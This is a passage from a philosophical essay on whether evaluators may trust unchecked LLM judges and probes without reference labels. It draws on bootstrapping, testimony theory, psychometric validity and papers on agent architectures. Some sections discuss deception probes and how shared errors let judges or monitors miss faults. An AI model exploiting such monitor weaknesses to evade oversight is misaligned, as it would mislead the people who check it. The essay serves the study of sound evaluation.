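Small risks add up, which makes step 3 look easier to deny, but over ten days they add up to too little for this to help. If a reliable gauge is right 99.9% of the time, it has a 0.999¹⁰ ≈ 99% chance of being right ten times in a row. Small risks matter more in a long book, where a reader can be justified in believing each sentence without being justified in believing that the book contains no mistakes.

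That leaves step 4. Suppose the gauge has five possible readings and an unreliable gauge picks one at random. The chance that it is right ten times in a row is (1/5)¹⁰, or about one in ten million. So if Roxanne is justified in believing that the gauge made no errors, she can hardly remain undecided about whether it is reliable.

Barnett concludes that we must either accept Roxanne's conclusion or reject step 1, and rejects step 1.

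### A stuck gauge would get the same score

Suppose the needle has jammed at "full". Every day Roxanne reads "full", believes the tank is full, and marks the reading correct. After ten days, the broken gauge also has a score of ten out of ten.

Bayes' theorem shows what this score is worth. Her odds that the gauge is working rather than broken, after she learns the score, should be

(odds beforehand) × Pr(ten out of ten | working) / Pr(ten out of ten | broken).

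Both probabilities are 1, since she marks every reading correct whatever it is. The odds therefore don't change, and they wouldn't change after a thousand days. If she had checked the gauge with a dipstick, and the fuel level had varied at random among the five readings, a stuck gauge would have had about a one in ten million chance of scoring ten out of ten, so a perfect score would have been excellent evidence that the gauge wasn't stuck.

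This doesn't contradict step 4. Ten correct readings would be strong evidence that the gauge works, but Roxanne's score only counts how often the gauge matches beliefs she copied from it. If the readings change from day to day, she learns that the needle isn't stuck, but she could learn that without believing any of the readings. A needle that moved at random would also score ten out of ten.

Starting with good evidence that a source is reliable doesn't make bootstrapping legitimate. Barnett adapts an example from Jonathan Weisberg in which Charles knows that his barometer is right either 95% or 100% of the time, and has no reason to favour either figure. For a hundred days he becomes certain of whatever the barometer reads, and so concludes that it is perfect. Charles had prior justification for trusting the barometer, but he trusted it too much. Barnett therefore adds a stricter rule, which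 applies when there is no special reason to expect one reading or to doubt it. A person's confidence in a reading should equal the source's expected reliability, the average of its possible accuracies weighted by how probable each is:

0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 95% = 97.5%.

If Charles had been 97.5% confident in each reading, the hundred days would not have made him any more confident that the barometer was perfect. Similarly, an evaluator who has tested an LLM judge and found it right about 90% of the time can't show that it is any better by treating its next thousand verdicts as correct.

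### Asking a source whether it is reliable

Unlike a fuel gauge, an LLM judge can answer questions about itself. Barnett uses the term "self-verification" for trusting a source's own claim that it is reliable, and distinguishes this from bootstrapping because the source might have answered "no".

Suppose a source is either always right or guesses at random, and the two are equally likely. Asked whether it is infallible, an infallible source will say "yes", and a guesser will say "yes" half the time. A "yes" therefore raises the probability that the source is infallible from 1/2 to 1/(1 + 0.5) = 2/3, which is some evidence but hardly enough for belief.

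The gain in expected reliability disappears if the source might also be always wrong, because such a source would claim to be infallible too. If all three possibilities start at 1/3, a claim of infallibility changes them to 0.4 for always right, 0.2 for guessing and 0.4 for always wrong, so the source's expected reliability is still one half. An evaluator who asks an LLM judge whether it is accurate has a similar problem. If good and bad judges nearly always say they are accurate, the answer is almost no evidence of accuracy.

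### What exactly did Roxanne do wrong?

Barnett thinks Roxanne's mistake was to believe the gauge on the first day without prior justification for thinking it reliable. Cohen's KR also rules out her belief at that point, at least when strengthened to require that knowledge of reliability come first. Barnett applies the demand for prior justification only to external sources, such as gauges and other people, and thinks we may trust our own faculties without meeting it. On this view, there is no further objection to using those faculties to check themselves. That seems too generous to the woman with the coloured cards. Her test was as uninformative as Roxanne's, because her eyes would have scored ten out of ten however badly she saw colours.

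Others accept the first belief but object to the final inference. Weisberg's No Feedback principle applies when a person draws intermediate conclusions from their evidence and then uses those to support a further conclusion. The argument fails if the original evidence wouldn't have supported the further conclusion strongly enough by itself. For example, someone who has seen 100 black ravens may infer that the next one will be black, but they can't count that raven as a 101st observation, use it to infer that the 102nd will be black, and keep growing more confident without seeing any more ravens. Roxanne does much the same when she treats her inferences about the fuel as measurements. Michael Titelbaum similarly proposes to ban "no-lose investigations", which can't produce a result against the hypothesis they are supposed to test.

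These rules describe well what is wrong with Roxanne's test, and No Feedback also deals with Charles. But they leave Roxanne justified in believing that the tank is full, so their defenders must still accept one of the unwelcome consequences that Barnett describes. No Feedback also covers only intermediate conclusions that a person has inferred. If the woman's belief that a card is red comes straight from experience, as dogmatists think, it isn't clear that the rule applies to her. Neither rule prevents self-verification either, as *Method Coherence and Epistemic Circularity* notes. Its example is Al, a fortune teller who looks into his crystal ball to find out whether crystal balls are reliable.

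That paper's own remedy is to add a condition to externalism. A belief is justified only if it comes from a reliable method that has also agreed often enough with the person's other methods. The person must have compared them at some time but need not remember doing so. Most drivers meet this condition because they notice how many litres they put in when the gauge reads "half". Roxanne doesn't meet it, so her first belief is unjustified even though the gauge is reliable.

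The paper compares the procedure to a group of people who set their watches by one another, without consulting an atomic clock. The comparison also shows the procedure's weak point, since the watches could agree perfectly and all be ten minutes slow. The condition requires reliability as well as agreement, so it would not justify anyone's belief about the time in that case. But people can observe just the agreement, which is good evidence of reliability only if the watches would not all be wrong in the same way.

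James Van Cleve accepts Roxanne's circle, and Michael Bergmann accepts some cases of it. Van Cleve does so because he thinks the alternative is scepticism, since we can't show that our faculties are reliable without using them. Bondy answers that tea-leaf readers and people who trust their gut can produce circular arguments of the same kind, so someone who relies on such an argument has a strong reason to doubt that this kind of argument usually leads to the truth. Bondy intends this objection to work for externalists too. An externalist might reply that perception and tea leaves are different sources, and that only the record of perception matters when we ask about perception. That reply is fair if we already know which source is reliable, but we were supposed to learn that from the circular argument.

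Whatever the right answer for perception, Van Cleve's reason doesn't extend to fuel gauges or LLM judges, which people can check by other means.

### Two judges instead of one

An evaluator without reference labels often checks whether a second LLM judge agrees with the first. This is better than Roxanne's procedure, because the second judge might disagree. How much better depends on how often the two judges make the same mistakes.

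Suppose two judges are each right about 80% of a set of pass-or-fail items. If their errors are independent, both are right about 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the items and both are wrong about 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. Two wrong judges must give the same answer on a pass-or-fail item, so the judges agree on 68% of the items. If they share every error, they agree on 100%.

| Items that both judges get wrong | How often they agree | How often they are right when they agree |
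|---|---|---|
| 4% (independent errors) | 68% | 94% |
| 10% | 80% | 87.5% |
| 20% (all errors shared) | 100% | 80% |

Further down the table, the judges agree more often, but their agreement is weaker evidence that their verdict is right. In the bottom row, a verdict that both judges give is no more likely to be right than a verdict from one.

An evaluator who sees only the agreement rate can't tell which row applies, or even whether the judges are right 80% of the time. If two judges agree on 90% of items, exactly one of them is right on each of the other 10%. Their average accuracy could therefore be anything from 5%, if they are wrong whenever they agree, to 95%, if they are right whenever they agree. Disagreement can give an evaluator a reason for doubt because it limits how accurate the judges can be, but agreement sets no useful lower limit. Even if the evaluator knows that the judges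 are equally accurate and make independent errors, 68% agreement fits an accuracy of 20% as well as 80%.

Some evidence suggests that language models do share errors. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) cites a 2025 finding by Goel and colleagues that a judge gives a model higher scores when the model's mistakes resemble the judge's own. This affects even a single judge, because it is most likely to overrate answers with mistakes it would have made itself. The three judges in the legal-reasoning study may have shared errors too.

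### De Wynter's No-Data Algorithm

In *Algorithmically Establishing Trust in Evaluators*, De Wynter (2025) offers a way to test a judge without reference labels. The method, called the No-Data Algorithm, borrows from zero-knowledge proofs, in which one party convinces another that it knows something without revealing what it knows. It requires a rubric of yes-or-no criteria, such as "the response must be in West Frisian". It assumes that an item's correct label depends only on which criteria the item meets and on a rule for combining them, such as a majority vote.

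The judge being tested is called the evaluator, and a second program, the verifier, challenges it. For each item they play several rounds:

- The evaluator produces a similar item, with a label that is supposed to be the same as the original's.
- The verifier picks one of two challenges at random. One checks whether the parts of the original have counterparts in the new item that fare the same on every criterion. The other checks whether the two items as wholes get the same results on the rubric.
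- If the evaluator fails, the game ends and the algorithm reverses its label with a chosen probability *φ*. If it passes, they play another round.

An evaluator that doesn't know how to label the item can prepare for only one of the two challenges. De Wynter derives a probability of (1/4)^*r* that such an evaluator gets through *r* rounds undetected, or about 1.6% for three rounds. This seems to assume that bluffing often fails even on the challenge the evaluator prepared for. An evaluator certain to pass that challenge would survive half of all rounds, and three in a row 12.5% of the time.

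The main theorem concerns an evaluator that labels a fraction *α* of the items correctly, where half the items belong to each class. After the algorithm has reversed some of its labels, the expected accuracy is at most

1 − (1 − *α*)(1 − *φ* + *φ*(1/4)^*r*).

With *α* = 0.8, *φ* = 0.5 and three rounds, this comes to about 90%. The improvement is possible because the theorem assumes the evaluator is bluffing on exactly the items it labels wrongly, so a failed challenge identifies a wrong label, which can be corrected by reversing it.

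De Wynter tested the algorithm on strings of ones and zeros, and then on chatbot responses in West Frisian that four native speakers had annotated. Each evaluator worked on data it was equipped to label and on data it was not. De Wynter used labels to train the decision tree, choose *φ* for the strings and tune GPT-4.1's prompts. He then used labels to measure the evaluators' actual accuracy.

| Evaluator and material | Labels correct | Items on which it passed every round |
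|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, familiar strings | 62.2% | 100% |
| Decision tree, unfamiliar strings | 54.2% | 4.8% |
| o3-mini, familiar strings | 99.8% | 81.3% |
| o3-mini, unfamiliar strings | 60.6% | 28.0% |
| GPT-4.1, West Frisian, familiar rubric | 76.3% | 86–88% |
| GPT-4.1, West Frisian, unfamiliar rubric | 51.5% | 1–1.4% |

The pass rate separates familiar from unfamiliar material very clearly, but it is a poor guide to accuracy. The decision tree passed every round on the familiar strings while labelling 38% of them wrongly, whereas o3-mini, which made almost no mistakes, passed on only 81%. De Wynter says an evaluator with low accuracy and a high pass rate is probably uninformed, but someone with no labels can't tell that the accuracy is low. The decision tree also violates the theorem's assumption, since it mislabelled many items without failing a single challenge on them.

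The algorithm avoids Roxanne's mistake in one respect, because the evaluator can fail. With the strings, the verifier was a simple program that applied the rubric by fixed rules, so it independently checked whether the evaluator could work with the criteria. The West Frisian test was less independent because GPT-4.1 served as both evaluator and verifier, with different prompts. De Wynter argues that this is not circular because the two prompts set different tasks and the verifier had been tuned on the familiar case before it was used on the unfamiliar one. But that tuning relied on labels, so part of the reason to trust the verifier came from the kind of data that the algorithm is meant to do without.

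GPT-4.1 may also have passed so often partly because the verifier misread the rubric in the same way. A smaller Qwen model that wasn't proficient in West Frisian passed on only about 35% of items with the familiar rubric. That doesn't show how much shared errors contributed, because Qwen differed from the verifier in both skill and origin. De Wynter also warns that the results are only as good as the rubric, so a judge could pass every round while applying criteria that miss what the evaluator wanted to know.

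### Can one language model vouch for another?

Software agents often consult other language models. An agent deciding whether to start a task might call a tool named "risk expert", which passes the question to a second model and returns the answer "high risk". Many agent frameworks then store this answer as an observation, alongside the results of database queries.

Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, argue that this gives the answer a status it hasn't earned. They call it semantic laundering when a poorly supported claim passes through a trusted interface and comes out counting as well supported, though nobody has made a new observation or applied a validated rule of inference. Their main theorem makes three assumptions about the software:

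- It treats outputs from the agent and from its tools as claims of the same type.
- It accepts every tool result as an observation, whatever kind of tool produced it.
- It allows claims generated by language models to affect how much trust it gives to other claims.

Under these assumptions, the agent can make a claim, send it to a second model for assessment, and raise the claim's status because the assessment was favourable. Romanchuk and Bondar conclude that circular justification is inevitable in such a system, even with a better second model, and they extend this conclusion to LLM judges. As a remedy, they propose dividing tools into observers (such as sensors and database queries), computations (such as sorting and filtering) and generators (such as language models), and never counting a generator's output as an observation.

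They are right that sending a claim through a tool doesn't support it, and their rule would stop a system from repeating Roxanne's first step. But the theorem proves less than they suggest. Under its definition, a justification is circular whenever one model's claim affects the standing of another's, and by that standard a second witness could never corroborate a first. If two judges are each right 80% of the time and make independent errors, a verdict they agree on is right 94% of the time. The second judge therefore adds support, even though both are language models.

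Romanchuk and Bondar also say that calibrating a judge can't solve the problem, because even an ideal language model produces claims rather than observations. But a comparison with human grades is an observation about the judge. If the judge matched careful graders on 190 of 200 answers, its verdict on a similar answer is good evidence, even if the software classifies it as a claim. An unchecked sensor can be as wrong as a language model. Sorting tools by type keeps an unchecked judge's output from counting as an observation, but it doesn't show whether the judge is valid.

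### The regress of evaluators

Mahran uses a simple model of noticing to explain why a judge can't find its own blind spots. In the model, every system sorts its inputs into groups whose members it can't tell apart, and its response to an input depends only on the group. Suppose a judge can't tell real citations from invented ones. It will treat two answers alike if they differ only in that respect, and its reports on how well it handled each will be the same. Running the judge a hundred times won't help, because every run has the same blind spot. A second judge helps only if it can distinguish some pair of inputs that the first can't.

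To discover what a judge misses, an evaluator therefore needs someone or something that draws distinctions the judge doesn't. That checker has limits too, and finding them would take another checker. Mahran notes that this regress has no privileged end point and that it applies to human evaluators as much as to language models. The regress resembles the ancient problem of the criterion, though it concerns which differences an evaluator can detect rather than whether anyone can know that a source is reliable.

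The regress is less damaging than it sounds. The next checker doesn't have to be better in every way, since two evaluators can each notice things the other misses, and together they can distinguish more than either can alone. Mahran also proves that a test can establish a minimum for how much a system distinguishes. In the simplest version, called the echo test, the evaluator sends an input and accepts any reply it can't distinguish from that input. A system that passes on every input must draw every distinction the evaluator draws, and it may draw more. Someone who wants to know whether a judge is good enough may not need to know its upper limit.

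But the minimum concerns only what a system can distinguish. A program that copies its input passes the echo test perfectly but can't grade anything, and a judge that can distinguish good answers from bad ones might still score the bad ones higher. Mahran's account explains why repeating a judge's verdicts can't expose its blind spots, but it offers no way to certify a judge without reference labels. The people who supply those labels also have blind spots, which only a checker who notices what they miss could reveal.

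## Do instruments deserve the trust we give our senses?

Suppose dogmatists are right about perception. If an evaluator looks at a screen that seems to show the number 600, this experience immediately justifies the belief that it does. But that belief is only about the screen, and the evaluator wanted to know about 1,000 answers.

Pryor's fuel gauge example has the same gap, since the driver's justification for believing the tank is empty rests on justification for believing the gauge reads "E". Pryor takes a similar view of someone who "sees" from a student's face that the student has passed an exam. An evaluator who has read thousands of verdicts may likewise stop noticing the step from "accepted" to "acceptable", but the step still needs support.

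Wright calls warrant that depends on background information in this way "theory-conditioned". Conservatives think even perceptual warrant is theory-conditioned, though the theory behind it is minimal and very general. Dogmatists make an exception for perception, but that exception gives them no reason to disagree with conservatives about gauges. Someone could still hold that people may believe instruments by default, but would need a separate argument.

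### Where default trust might end

Ernest Sosa treats the senses and instruments differently. *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI* (Freiman, 2023) explains that Sosa thinks we may trust our senses by default because evolution gave them to us and we can't have a rational basis for trusting them. He thinks instruments do need such a basis, and that it comes from experience. On his view, the more often an instrument gives true outputs, the more support its user has for thinking it reliable. Freiman objects that Sosa doesn't explain how the user finds out that the outputs are true. This is a serious omission, since Roxanne also used her gauge every day without ever learning the right answer another way.

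Keith Lehrer distinguishes instruments that aid the senses, such as reading glasses, from those that provide information we couldn't otherwise get, such as microscopes. To learn something through a microscope, a person must accept that the instrument and the theory behind it are trustworthy. An LLM judge doesn't fit either description well. Anyone could read the 1,000 answers without it, but the evaluator doesn't see the answers through the judge as they would through glasses. A probe is more like a microscope, because nobody can see deception by looking at a list of activations.

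Tyler Burge, by contrast, allows default trust in some machines. In 1977 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to complete their proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. The program checked 1,834 cases, which would have taken too long by hand. Duede and Davey, in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, defend Burge's view that Appel and Haken could believe the printout as long as they had no reason to think the computer was malfunctioning. In the same way, mathematicians who remember proving an earlier step rely on their memory without first testing it. The program deserved this trust because it did what Appel and Haken would have done themselves, and they could say at any point what it was doing. A thermometer doesn't deserve default trust, because trusting one involves more than reasoning.

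Duede and Davey think that neural networks and large language models fail this test because nobody can say what procedure they follow. A good track record can give people inductive justification for believing these systems' outputs, but people have no default right to believe them. Even Appel and Haken's program needed testing before anyone could be confident that it carried out the intended steps. Burge doesn't count those tests as part of the warrant for the theorem, but his view doesn't support skipping them.

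A linear probe gets a mixed result on the test. Anyone can follow the arithmetic that turns activations of 2, −1 and 0.5 into a score of 1.2. But nobody would decide whether a speaker was lying by calculating that sum, so the probe isn't reasoning about deception as a human would. By Burge's standard, an evaluator might take the score itself for granted but would still need evidence that it indicates deception.

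For mathematics, Duede and Davey suggest having language models write their proofs in a formal language. A transparent program can then check each step, so people can rely on the checker instead of the model. Evaluators can also use a program to check answers when the correct answer has a definite form, such as a number. No such program can check whether an explanation is clear or advice is kind, so evaluators use LLM judges for these questions.

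### A stranger's word

An LLM judge may write that a response "answers the question but leaves out the side effects". This looks more like a colleague's report than a reading from a fuel gauge, and many philosophers think we may believe what people tell us without checking up on them.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* sets out the dispute with the case of a stranger who says your team won last night. You don't know whether the stranger usually tells the truth, and you have no reason for doubt. Non-reductionists say you may believe the stranger, because people have a right to believe what others tell them unless they have reason to doubt it. Reductionists say you also need positive reasons to think the stranger is reliable, and those reasons can't ultimately rest on testimony.

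Both sides have persuasive examples. A traveller newly arrived in a country asks a passer-by for directions and hears that the hotel is three blocks away. The traveller seems justified in believing this, despite knowing almost nothing about the passer-by. Three-year-olds also seem to learn from their parents, although they are too young to have confirmed much of what their parents have told them. On the other side, it would be gullible to believe an anonymous blogger merely because nothing counted against the post. Jennifer Lackey imagines someone finding a notebook that aliens have dropped. It is written in what looks like English and says that tigers have eaten some of the aliens' friends. The finder has no reason to doubt this, but it would be odd to believe it.

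Reductionists disagree about what the positive reasons must show. Global reductionists require reasons to think testimony is generally reliable. This leads to a regress, since a person would need Bill's word to confirm what Alice said and Carly's word to confirm that Bill is honest. Testimony is also too varied to have one useful degree of reliability, because friends who are excellent sources on their own taste in music may be poor ones on politics. Local reductionists avoid both problems by asking only whether *this* speaker is reliable on *this* occasion. The local version also suits LLM judges better, because a judge may do well on short answers and badly on long transcripts.

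The traveller's case supports unchecked judges less than it may seem. The traveller knows that people usually know their own neighbourhood and gain nothing by misdirecting visitors. Tim Kenyon argues that such contextual knowledge can supply the positive reasons reductionists require. An evaluator may know similar things about a judge, for instance that people have tested related models on similar tasks. An evaluator who knew nothing like this would be closer to the finder of the notebook, but slightly better off because the judge learned from human writing.

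Thomas Reid's defence of presumptive trust is also hard to extend to judges. He thought that people have a natural tendency to tell the truth, a matching tendency to believe what they hear, and some sense of when not to trust a speaker. Evidence from social psychology suggests that people are not very good at detecting false testimony even from one another. There is little reason to expect them to do better with software that can be as fluent when it is wrong as when it is right.

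Some philosophers propose a compromise in which the hearer needs only enough reason to make relying on the speaker not irrational, but the speaker must actually be reliable. This combines a weak version of the conservative's demand with the externalist's. Suppose the two evaluators with unchecked judges each have some modest reason to trust their judge. On the compromise view, only the evaluator with the accurate judge could be justified.

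### Does it matter whether a verdict is testimony?

According to Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, most accounts of testimony require the speaker to intend to communicate something, and present AI systems probably have no such intentions. Bell therefore suggests treating them *as if* they were human testifiers, just as scientists use a model of one thing to reason about another. Freiman thinks that neither instruments nor testimony is the right category, because theories of instruments were designed for signs like a needle or a green light, and theories of testimony assume a human speaker. Freiman proposes a third category, "technology-based beliefs". Iizuka (2024), in *Taking It Not at Face Value*, also finds problems with the category of instrument-based beliefs and offers a new classification.

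Putting the judge in a new category doesn't by itself settle what an evaluator must believe. Theories of instruments and reductionist theories of testimony both require the evaluator to have some reason to trust the judge. To avoid this requirement, someone would have to show that non-reductionists are right about people and that the presumptive right to trust testimony that they defend also covers machines. Modeling the judge as a testifier can't establish the second point, because it assumes the likeness that needs to be shown.

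For a reliabilist, the classification hardly matters. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) note in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* that, on this view, an AI system can produce justified outputs if it reliably tracks the truth, even if it doesn't understand truth or intend anything. But they want trustworthy systems to *demonstrate* their competence, so they don't treat unobserved reliability as enough for public trust.

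*Science Denial, Cognitive Command and the Theory-Ladenness of Observation* (Wright, 2024) gives a more general argument for default trust. Nobody can check the record of every newspaper, textbook and mechanic before believing them, and we often lack the expertise to try. We could check a source's reliability only by consulting other sources. Wright concludes that the reliability of our sources generally has to be a prop, meaning a condition we may take for granted, and that anyone who suspends this trust must justify doing so.

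This argument depends on safeguards that the unchecked judge lacks. Wright describes a "cognitive welfare state", in which institutions reward people for finding things out and guard against mistakes and lies, so individuals can trust sources that others are checking. That is a good reason to believe a published comparison of a judge with human graders without repeating it, but it gives little reason to believe a judge that nobody has compared with anything. This is especially true for an evaluator, whose job is to be one of the people who do the checking.

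### Four things to specify

Wright argues that the dispute between liberals and conservatives about a source always concerns four things together: a target proposition, the evidence for it, a condition that must hold for the evidence to count, and a kind of warrant, such as knowledge or justified belief. Calling someone a liberal or a conservative about a source is too simple unless these are specified. The conservative says that the evidence provides this warrant only if the person already has some specified warrant for accepting the condition. The liberal says it is enough that the person has no warrant for thinking the condition false.

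Wright calls the third item an authenticity-condition. Anyone who doubts an authenticity-condition must also doubt that the method works or that its result means anything, *whatever the result*. The claim that about 600 answers are acceptable is not an authenticity-condition, because an evaluator who doubted it would have to doubt a count of 600 but not a count of 200. If the definition left out "whatever the result", the claim would qualify, and conservatives would be requiring evaluators to have support for a result before obtaining that result.

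| | Glance at a wall | Judge's verdict | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target proposition | The wall is red | This answer is acceptable | The model is being deceptive in this text |
| Evidence | The wall looks red | The judge accepted the answer | The score is 1.2 and the threshold is 1 |
| Authenticity-condition | My eyes are working properly | The judge can distinguish acceptable answers of this kind from unacceptable ones | High scores go with deception in texts like this one |
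| Kind of warrant | Knowledge | Justified belief | Justified belief |

To learn anything from the judge's verdict, the evaluator relies on the judge, on their own eyes to read the verdict, and on the software to have saved it next to the right answer. They might sensibly and consistently be liberal about their eyes, trusting them without prior support, and conservative about the judge, requiring such support first. They might also require prior support for knowing that the answer is acceptable, but not for justifiably believing it.

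Nobody is a liberal about every combination of the four, because that would mean believing the alien notebook and any unfamiliar dial whose label they could read. A conservative also can't require a completed check of every condition, because each check has conditions of its own. The useful question is which conditions need independent support.

An entitlement may cover the table's condition for the evaluator's eyesight but not its condition for the judge, which people can check by reading some of the answers. The probe's condition is open to a further doubt because researchers chose the weights to separate two groups of texts. If the deceptive texts in the training set were also longer, or about different subjects, the weights may have separated the groups by length or subject. An evaluator who has thought of this has a specific doubt to answer, which someone glancing at a wall usually does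 not.

Wright considers adding a fifth item, the interests at stake. A conservative might reasonably require more and better evidence for a condition when a mistake would have serious consequences. In 2014 Wright was less sure that high stakes could make evidence necessary where it otherwise wouldn't be. The later *Perceptual Justification* seems closer to allowing this, since on its account the stakes help determine which conditions a person may take for granted.

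### Having a warrant and claiming one

Wright thinks liberals are more convincing about what it takes to *have* a warrant, and conservatives about what it takes to *claim* one. Someone who says a blue jay has landed on the bird feeder can't also say they have no view on whether they can tell a blue jay from a robin. Their claim commits them to thinking they can, even if they didn't need a warrant for thinking so to see that it was a blue jay.

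Wright compares claims to have warrant with claims of innocence in court. A defendant can be innocent without being able to show it, but a claim of innocence has to stand up to evidence and argument. A published evaluation has to do the same, so an evaluator who writes that about 600 answers are acceptable can't also say they have no view on whether the judge that graded them works.

An evaluator can write that the judge *accepted* 600 answers, which is true however bad the judge is. This is honest but not very informative, and it is hard to claim only that. Once the evaluator puts the number in a column headed "answer quality", or concludes that one chatbot is better than another, they are making a claim about the answers again.

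This seems to settle the matter in the conservative's favour for evaluators, since making claims is their job. It rules out public agnosticism about the judge. Wright also requires people who claim a warrant to be able to rationally discount doubts about it, so evaluators need more than a favourable view of the judge, which anyone could profess. An entitlement may allow them to discount doubts about their eyesight, but if they have no entitlement to trust the judge, they need evidence.

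The argument also applies only to claims. An evaluator might run the judge on twenty versions of a prompt, look at the scores, and privately come to believe that the seventh version is best. The argument doesn't show that this belief is unjustified, because the evaluator hasn't claimed anything. A dogmatist who extended dogmatism to judges could still defend the belief, and so could an externalist if the judge is in fact valid.

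### The externalist's answer

Externalists can resist the argument even for published claims. As Wright acknowledges, they can also apply their theory to a person's warrant for thinking that they have a warrant. For example, an evaluator who has worked with dozens of judges might become good at recognising the accurate ones without being able to explain how. Their feeling that a particular judge works would then come from a reliable process. An externalist can say that the evaluator is justified in believing the judge's figure, and in believing that they are justified, even if they can't persuade a critic.

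Wright replies that this leaves people no better able to tell whether they have knowledge. The externalist can accept this and still be right about justification, because being justified differs from being able to show that one is.

But externalists have to consider the readers as well as the evaluator. Suppose a second evaluator feels equally strongly that a bad judge is valid, and both evaluators write the same report, with the same confidence and no evidence about their judges. Believing such reports is a reliable process only if most judges that evaluators vouch for in this way are valid. If many are not, the reader's belief is unjustified by the externalist's own standard, even when the report happens to come from the first evaluator. A report that describes a good check gives its readers a better process. Externalists therefore have a reason to want evaluators to publish their evidence,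 although they deny that the evaluators needed it for their own beliefs.

Sparrow and Flenady (2025) argue in *The Testimony Gap* that a machine's "assertions" can justify belief or action only where people accept responsibility for them. This seems too strong as a general claim about belief. If a machine judge has usually agreed with careful graders, its next verdict is good evidence whether or not anyone has accepted responsibility for it. An evaluator's willingness to take the blame also wouldn't make a bad judge more accurate. But the requirement is reasonable for published results, because a reader who finds a mistake needs someone to take responsibility for it.

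The evaluator may not be able to gather all the evidence alone. *Critically Engaged Pragmatism*, a proposal about AI tools that assess the credibility of research, asks the makers of these tools to report fully how they designed, trained and tested them. Scientific communities would then examine how reliable each tool is for a specific purpose. The same information would help an evaluator find out whether a judge built to grade short answers has ever graded transcripts.

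### Believing a verdict and acting on it

Someone who shouldn't believe a method's output may still have good reason to use it. Wright accepts that a person whose only tape measure may be inaccurate can adopt its reading as a working assumption, and that might be enough for buying a cheap tablecloth. Wright also quotes Hans Reichenbach's example of a fisherman who casts a net into an unknown part of the sea. The fisherman doesn't know whether he will catch anything, but he knows he has to cast the net if he wants fish.

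Whether to act on an unchecked method depends partly on how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose a company will choose between two chatbots by following an LLM judge that has a 10% chance of being invalid (the figures are invented). For simplicity, assume a valid judge leads to the right choice and an invalid one to the wrong choice. A conclusive check of the judge costs £500, and if the judge fails, the company can still choose correctly at no further cost.

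| Cost of a wrong choice | Expected loss without the check | Cost of the check | Does the check pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| £20,000 | 0.1 × £20,000 = £2,000 | £500 | Yes |
| £2,000 | 0.1 × £2,000 = £200 | £500 | No |

In general, the check is worth buying when the probability that the judge is invalid, multiplied by the cost of a wrong choice, is greater than the cost of the check. Real checks can miss invalid judges. A check that detects an invalid judge 70% of the time, and never fails a valid one, saves an average of £1,400 in the first case and is still worth buying. At a detection rate of 20%, it saves an average of £400, which is less than it costs.

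An evaluator may also use the same judge many times. Ten separate choices, each costing £2,000 if it is wrong, have a total expected loss of £2,000. A single £500 check is then worthwhile, as long as the material is similar enough for the check to cover all ten. If the company considered each choice separately, it would skip the check every time, because £500 is more than the £200 expected loss on one choice.

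The calculation requires a probability that the judge is valid, not a belief that it is. A rough probability is sometimes enough. When a wrong choice costs £20,000, the check is worth buying if the chance that the judge is invalid is above 2.5%, so an evaluator who can't decide whether that chance is 10% or 50% should buy it. When a wrong choice costs £2,000, the threshold is 25%, and the same evaluator can't tell whether to buy it.

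The probability also needs a basis. If people had tested fifty similar judges and found five invalid, 10% would be a reasonable estimate. That record doesn't rest on this judge's verdicts, so it counts as prior justification of a limited kind. A conservative could therefore say that the calculation reduces the demand for prior justification but doesn't remove it. Someone with no information could still pick a number, but the answer would be no more reliable than that guess.

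Deciding whether to check the judge doesn't settle whether to believe it is valid. In the £2,000 case the company is right not to buy the check, but this gives it no more reason to think the judge is valid. In the £20,000 case it should buy the check even if a 90% chance of validity is enough to justify believing the judge.

Readers of a published result may have more at stake than the evaluator. An evaluator who stands to lose £2,000 can reasonably skip checking the judge and publish the result, but a reader who might lose £20,000 by relying on it needs to know that nobody did the check.

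## What testing theory and courts require before a method is used

Schools and courts also rely on methods whose mistakes mostly harm someone other than the person who chose the method. Both have had to work out what the person choosing a method must show before using it. In psychometrics, the theory of mental testing, the debate starts with what it means for a test to be valid, and the two main answers differ much as externalists and conservatives do.

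### Two definitions of a valid test

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, hold that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if two conditions are met:

- The attribute exists.
- Variations in the attribute cause variations in the test's results.

A mercury thermometer meets both conditions, because temperature exists and a rise in it makes the mercury expand. It would meet them even if nobody understood heat. A thermometer that always reads five degrees too high also meets them, so this kind of validity differs somewhat from being right often enough.

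The psychologist Samuel Messick defined validity as a judgement about how well evidence and theory support the conclusions and actions people base on test scores. Validity in this sense comes in degrees. Michael Kane later turned the idea into a step-by-step procedure for testing those conclusions. Hood (2009), in *Validity in Psychological Testing and Scientific Realism*, describes Borsboom as treating validity as a property of instruments and Messick as treating it as a property of the inferences people make.

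The best argument for Messick and Kane's view is that the same scores can support one conclusion and not another. A vocabulary test may show how many French words someone knows without showing that they could work as an interpreter. On this view, nobody can say whether the test is valid without knowing which conclusion it is meant to support.

Borsboom and his co-authors reply that the evidence has to be evidence *of* something, and that correlation isn't enough. A device that detects thunder will correlate almost perfectly with the presence of lightning, but it still detects thunder. They therefore want researchers to study how the attribute being measured affects the scores, instead of how it relates to other attributes.

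They also object that Messick's definition makes validity depend on what people know. Suppose a study supports a test and someone later finds a mistake in the study. By Messick's definition, the test's scores were more valid last year than they are now, although neither the test nor the people taking it have changed. It seems more natural to say that people were wrong about the test last year. Psychologists often talk this way. Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, complains that the construct validity of many popular measures is *unknown*, which suggests that there is a fact about their validity that nobody has discovered.

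Kane's side can object that the causal definition leaves out most of what a test user has to decide. It also fits some tests badly. Kane pointed out that some attributes are tendencies to do well on a range of tasks. "Driving skill" may be a summary of how someone drives, not a hidden cause of it. An employer who gives applicants a puzzle with wooden blocks may not care what the puzzle measures, so long as the scores predict who will do the job well. Higgins, Kaplan and colleagues follow Borsboom in tying validity to measurement and causes. In *Rethinking psychological measurement*, they contrast this view with current guidelines, which also cover predictions like the employer's. They could call the employer's puzzle useful without calling it valid, and the remaining disagreement would be mostly about the word "valid".

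### An arithmetic test for pupils who are learning English

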